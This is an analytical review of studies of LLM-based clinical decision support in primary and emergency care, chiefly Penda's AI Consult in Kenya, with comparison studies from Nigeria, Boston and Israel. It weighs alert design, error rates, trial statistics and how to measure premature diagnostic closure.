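Penda's staff found several faults when they tried the tool themselves, and others when they watched clinicians use it.

| Problem | Effect on clinicians | Penda's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy | They had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back | Run the model when the clinician leaves a field |
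| Acknowledging a red alert set off a new check of half-written notes | They got one red pop-up after another | Stop treating an acknowledgment as a reason to run the model |
| Missing details in the patient's history set off too many red alerts | They would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy the tool | Set a more lenient threshold, using clearer explanations and examples in the instructions |
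| Replies slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Advice arrived too late to use | Rewrite the software so that replies took under three seconds on average |

Penda also considered speed when choosing a model. It preferred GPT-4o to models that reason longer before answering, because a better answer would be of little use after the clinician had moved on.

Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, but made its tool more tolerant of other gaps in the history and examination. This was sensible, since Korom and colleagues found that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low. But the change has a drawback for premature closure. The woman's doctor needs to know that nobody has examined her legs, and a more lenient tool might show that only as a yellow bell, or not at all.

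The green check mark was itself a fix. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still on its way. But a check mark beside a diagnosis also looks like agreement, and the agreement is often wrong. When physicians later reviewed a sample of visits, they found a meaningful diagnostic error in 20.5% of those where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green. The figure was 35.3% for yellow and 46.2% for red. The colors do carry information, but about one green diagnosis in five may have been a false confirmation. (Some of these visits belonged to clinicians who couldn't see the colors, so the figure describes the model's verdicts and not their effect on anyone.)

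### Why clinicians needed coaching

To measure whether clinicians acted on alerts, Penda used what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating was still red in at least one category. A visit stays red if the clinician changes nothing after a red alert, but if the clinician changes the plan, the model runs again and will probably return yellow or green.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. At first, the "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference.

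Penda's reviewers judged the red alerts generally sound, so bad advice didn't seem to be the main reason clinicians didn't act on them. Some clinicians may not have seen the alerts, because replies were slow and, for a period, red alerts weren't reliably visible. Others wrote up the visit afterward, when the patient might already have collected the medication. Still others may have disagreed with the alert or dismissed it unread.

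From March, Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and wait for AI Consult to respond before taking the next step. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how they used it. Managers also told clinicians their own "left in red" rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it.

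The rate of red visits can fall without clinicians thinking any better. A clinician who knows that managers are counting red visits can clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes or accepting a suggestion without much thought. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left essentially no visits in red. This would be ideal only if every alert were right, and the physician reviewers found a meaningful diagnostic error in fewer than half of the visits whose diagnosis stayed red. Ranking clinicians by how few visits they leave in red could encourage automation bias, although Korom and colleagues found no sign that it harmed anyone.

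### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool. They report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about AI Consult, judged the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%). They also made 13% fewer treatment errors, 10% fewer errors in choosing tests and 32% fewer in taking the history. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer per 18 visits, which implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35% to 29%.

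During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6.4%, and chance could explain it. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that coaching mattered. That is plausible, but Penda was still fixing the software in the first month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of the fixes.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among those with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the model's first rating was red in any category fell from 45% to 35%, while the share among the others stayed at 45% to 50%. Clinicians with the tool were avoiding problems before it flagged them, not losing skill as critics fear, though they may partly have learned to write notes that the model rates well. Testing their skill would require removing the tool and comparing their diagnoses with those of clinicians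 who never had it.

The main weakness of the error figures is that the physicians judged notes, which AI Consult changes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Reviewers could mark a diagnosis as too specific for the documentation to support, and a clinician could correct that fault by writing down more evidence for the same diagnosis. Korom and colleagues did find fewer main diagnoses that reviewers considered probably wrong, so better writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a reviewer who never met the patient can't tell whether the clinician overlooked something and left it out of the record.

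The reviewers also disagreed often. Two reviewers judging the same visit agreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error only modestly more often than chance would predict. This kind of disagreement usually hides a real difference between groups rather than creating a false one, so it casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its direction.

OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis and reporting. Other members of the team worked for Penda. The reviewers didn't know which group each visit came from, which protects against the most obvious bias, but neither organization was neutral.

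Clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the model had run many times. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Penda's safety reports show more directly what an alert might do. In the group without visible alerts, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died. These signs can point to a clot in the lung, among other things, and the model, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the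 child's breathing. This happened in the first month, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. In three other reports, the patient had left early or the record lacked the crucial detail, so no alert could have helped.

The study measured the overall quality of care, not premature closure. The reviewers could judge that a diagnosis was probably wrong, but they could not tell whether the clinician had considered the right one and rejected it or had stopped looking.

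### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same tool with an outcome that doesn't depend on the quality of the notes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient was in. Family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed.

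Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital or emergency service, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the tool, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no effect or a small harm.

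The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, which can happen when one group sees more of its patients at clinics where failure is common. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the clinicians didn't see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the patients in the AI group and 13% of the others.

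In a hypothetical example with two clinics, the tool lowers the failure rate at both, but most of the AI group's patients are at the clinic with the higher rate.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

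The tool looks harmful in the bottom row even though it helped at both clinics. An adjusted analysis avoids this by mostly comparing patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. That fits this explanation, although each clinic had too few failures to show much on its own.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is based on only 196 failures and depends on a statistical model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had eight more failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the likely effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

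The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Most patients at these clinics have infections, and most recover whatever the clinician decides.

Several features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its clinicians feedback, so care without the tool was probably better than at many other clinics. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share ideas. The trial also began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

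### Better notes, but few new diagnoses

Six Kenyan family physicians also judged the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%), and ratings for treatment plans improved by a similar amount. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this result in its headline. These ratings have the same weakness as those in the earlier study. The software even let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a reviewer could have been grading text written by the model.

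The trial also counted how often clinicians diagnosed certain conditions, which is a closer measure of whether AI Consult helped them notice something they had missed. A clinician who focuses on a patient's cough, for example, may miss that the patient also has high blood pressure. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% of adults in the other group. Among young children assessed for malnutrition, they diagnosed it in 38% of the AI group and 36% of the other group. Chance could explain both differences. The tool may have helped with other diagnoses, but these figures provide no evidence that it made clinicians look beyond the patient's main complaint.

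Treatment failure doesn't measure premature closure either, because it combines missed diagnoses with slow recoveries and poor prescriptions, and leaves out any missed diagnosis that caused no trouble within two weeks. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, so the trial provides little evidence about people like the woman with heart failure.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly so. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

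Clinicians ignored the advice outright in 23% of the visits, which is low next to the roughly 80% of drug interaction alerts that clinicians override elsewhere. But the reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of the visits, so they must have objected to many of the partial responses too. For instance, a clinician might have added a missing detail to the notes but left the treatment unchanged.

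Nobody added incentives to use the tool during the trial, so the result shows what clinicians do with mostly good advice when nobody is counting their red visits. A hospital that wants the effect Penda achieved in March 2025 may have to pay for the coaching as well as the software. The software is the cheap part, with the model costing about 4 cents per patient.

If clinicians followed the tool's advice more often, that would carry its own risk, as records from the tool's first version show. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 Kenyan visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final record. In 118 visits, the revised notes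 fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft.

Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases from that version and found no harmful advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Whatever the reason for the difference, the small internal audit was a poor guide to safety. The model or its instructions may have changed between the two reviews, or the later reviewers may have used a stricter standard.

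### Judges who had examined the patient

To deal with the problem of judging notes, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used physicians who had seen the same patients. The study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have three years of training. The health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a full plan, including a diagnosis. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. Next, a physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently. After seeing any test results, the physician compared the two versions of the plan without being told which one had used the LLM.

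This study used a clinician-first workflow and recorded the diagnosis before and after the advice. It comes closer to measuring closure than any other live study here because it shows whether clinicians reconsidered a diagnosis they had already made.

After reading the LLM's feedback, health workers changed the recorded diagnosis for 41% of the 660 patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

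But the physicians saw almost no improvement in the diagnoses. They judged that 42.6% of the original plans were missing a diagnosis that needed treatment and that 18.6% included a wrong or unnecessary one. The feedback changed the first figure by 0.0 percentage points and the second by 0.2. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 2 points in either. So health workers were willing to reconsider, but what they changed rarely brought them closer to the right answer. (Some of the changes may have been minor, such as a different label for the same condition.)

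The results for laboratory testing were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever the health worker had planned. The LLM's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. The share of patients whose anemia the health worker's plan would have missed fell only from 10.0% to 9.8%. The physicians also missed 10.0%. For malaria, the feedback led health workers to drop 30 unnecessary tests. After the feedback, a health worker also dropped one test that would have been positive, but this was the health worker's mistake, since the LLM had advised confirming the result before treatment.

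The feedback averaged 3.8 suggested changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Another LLM classified the suggestions, and one that departs from a single physician's plan isn't necessarily bad. But the pattern matches the melanoma experiment, in which clinicians were also poor at telling right advice from wrong.

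Incomplete notes explain part of the failure. Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the same plans again, but replaced the health worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's. The LLM's test suggestions moved closer to the physician's choices, but its other suggestions hardly improved.

The study also tested how much the choice of judge matters. Three academic physicians read the notes for 59 of the patients, mostly those for whom the treating physician had seen a large risk or a large change. By the academics' count, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower when the plans were written with the LLM. By the treating physicians' count, it was only 4 points lower for the same patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave more credit to the extra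 care that the LLM recommended. They may have been right, because they had more training, or the treating physicians may have known that the extra care wouldn't work for those patients.

This comparison weakens the case that AI Consult improves diagnosis, since both Kenyan studies relied on physicians who read notes, but it doesn't refute that case. The Nigerian tool was a prototype with different instructions. Its users had narrower training, and because they didn't treat the patients, they may have taken less care over the final plan. Penda had also spent months adjusting AI Consult to its clinics.

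### AI-first in Boston, and a pilot that lost its users

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. In Boston, one hundred adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. Each patient's doctor then received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses.

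The AI, AMIE, took each patient's history before the doctor saw them, so the doctor's view of the case didn't influence it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was correct for 55. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

The accuracy figure may be too high. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, and the doctor who recorded it had usually been given AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. In those cases, if the doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and the patient recovered, the researchers would have counted the suggestion as correct even if it was wrong. AMIE did tend to score higher for these patients, although their cases may also have been easier.

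Every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues measured safety, satisfaction and the quality of the diagnoses, but not whether an early list made doctors consider more possibilities or fewer. The doctors also didn't always read the list. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they'd had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit.

Emergency care would be a closer match to the case of the woman with heart failure, but there is less evidence from that setting. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, found that only 8 of 20 studies evaluated AI in live or prospective use. Several of those covered narrow tasks, such as detecting heart attacks or screening for hepatitis C.

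*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early test of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The hospital introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. They may have found its advice unhelpful or been too busy to look at it. The results concern safety and use, so they don't show whether SHAKED changed anyone's mind about a diagnosis. Four weeks may also be too short to judge such a tool, since clinicians at Penda were still leaving most red alerts unresolved after the first month.

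Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED at Rambam hospital in Israel, fears that doctors who keep using such systems could gradually lose the ability to think without help, according to *בני אדם טועים יותר* (שחף, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet. Shelly proposes that the software leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete alone. For the woman, that step might be to name the finding that heart failure doesn't explain, though how well this worked would depend heavily on which step the designers chose.

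### What a direct measure of closure would need

These studies didn't count cases like one that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described to NPR. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold and said he "would have just gone home" without a yellow alert that flagged his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

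The alert did what a second look should do. While the child was still in the room, it flagged a finding that the working diagnosis didn't explain, and it led to an examination rather than just a new entry in the notes. It was a yellow alert, so Njeri was free to ignore it. But the trial could record a visit like this only as a well-rated diagnosis or as the absence of a treatment failure.

Penda already records much of what a direct measure would need. Each time the model runs, the system stores the notes as they stood and the model's verdict. It can also run silently for a comparison group. Researchers could count how often a clinician entered one diagnosis, then recorded a new examination or test, and then changed the diagnosis. They could compare that rate between clinicians who saw the alerts and those who didn't. A physician who examined the same patients, as in Kano, could judge how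 many of the changes were right.

The count would have to include the changes that were wrong. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong. But a fast heart rate is common in babies with a fever. Most of these babies have healthy hearts, and some of them would see a specialist unnecessarily.
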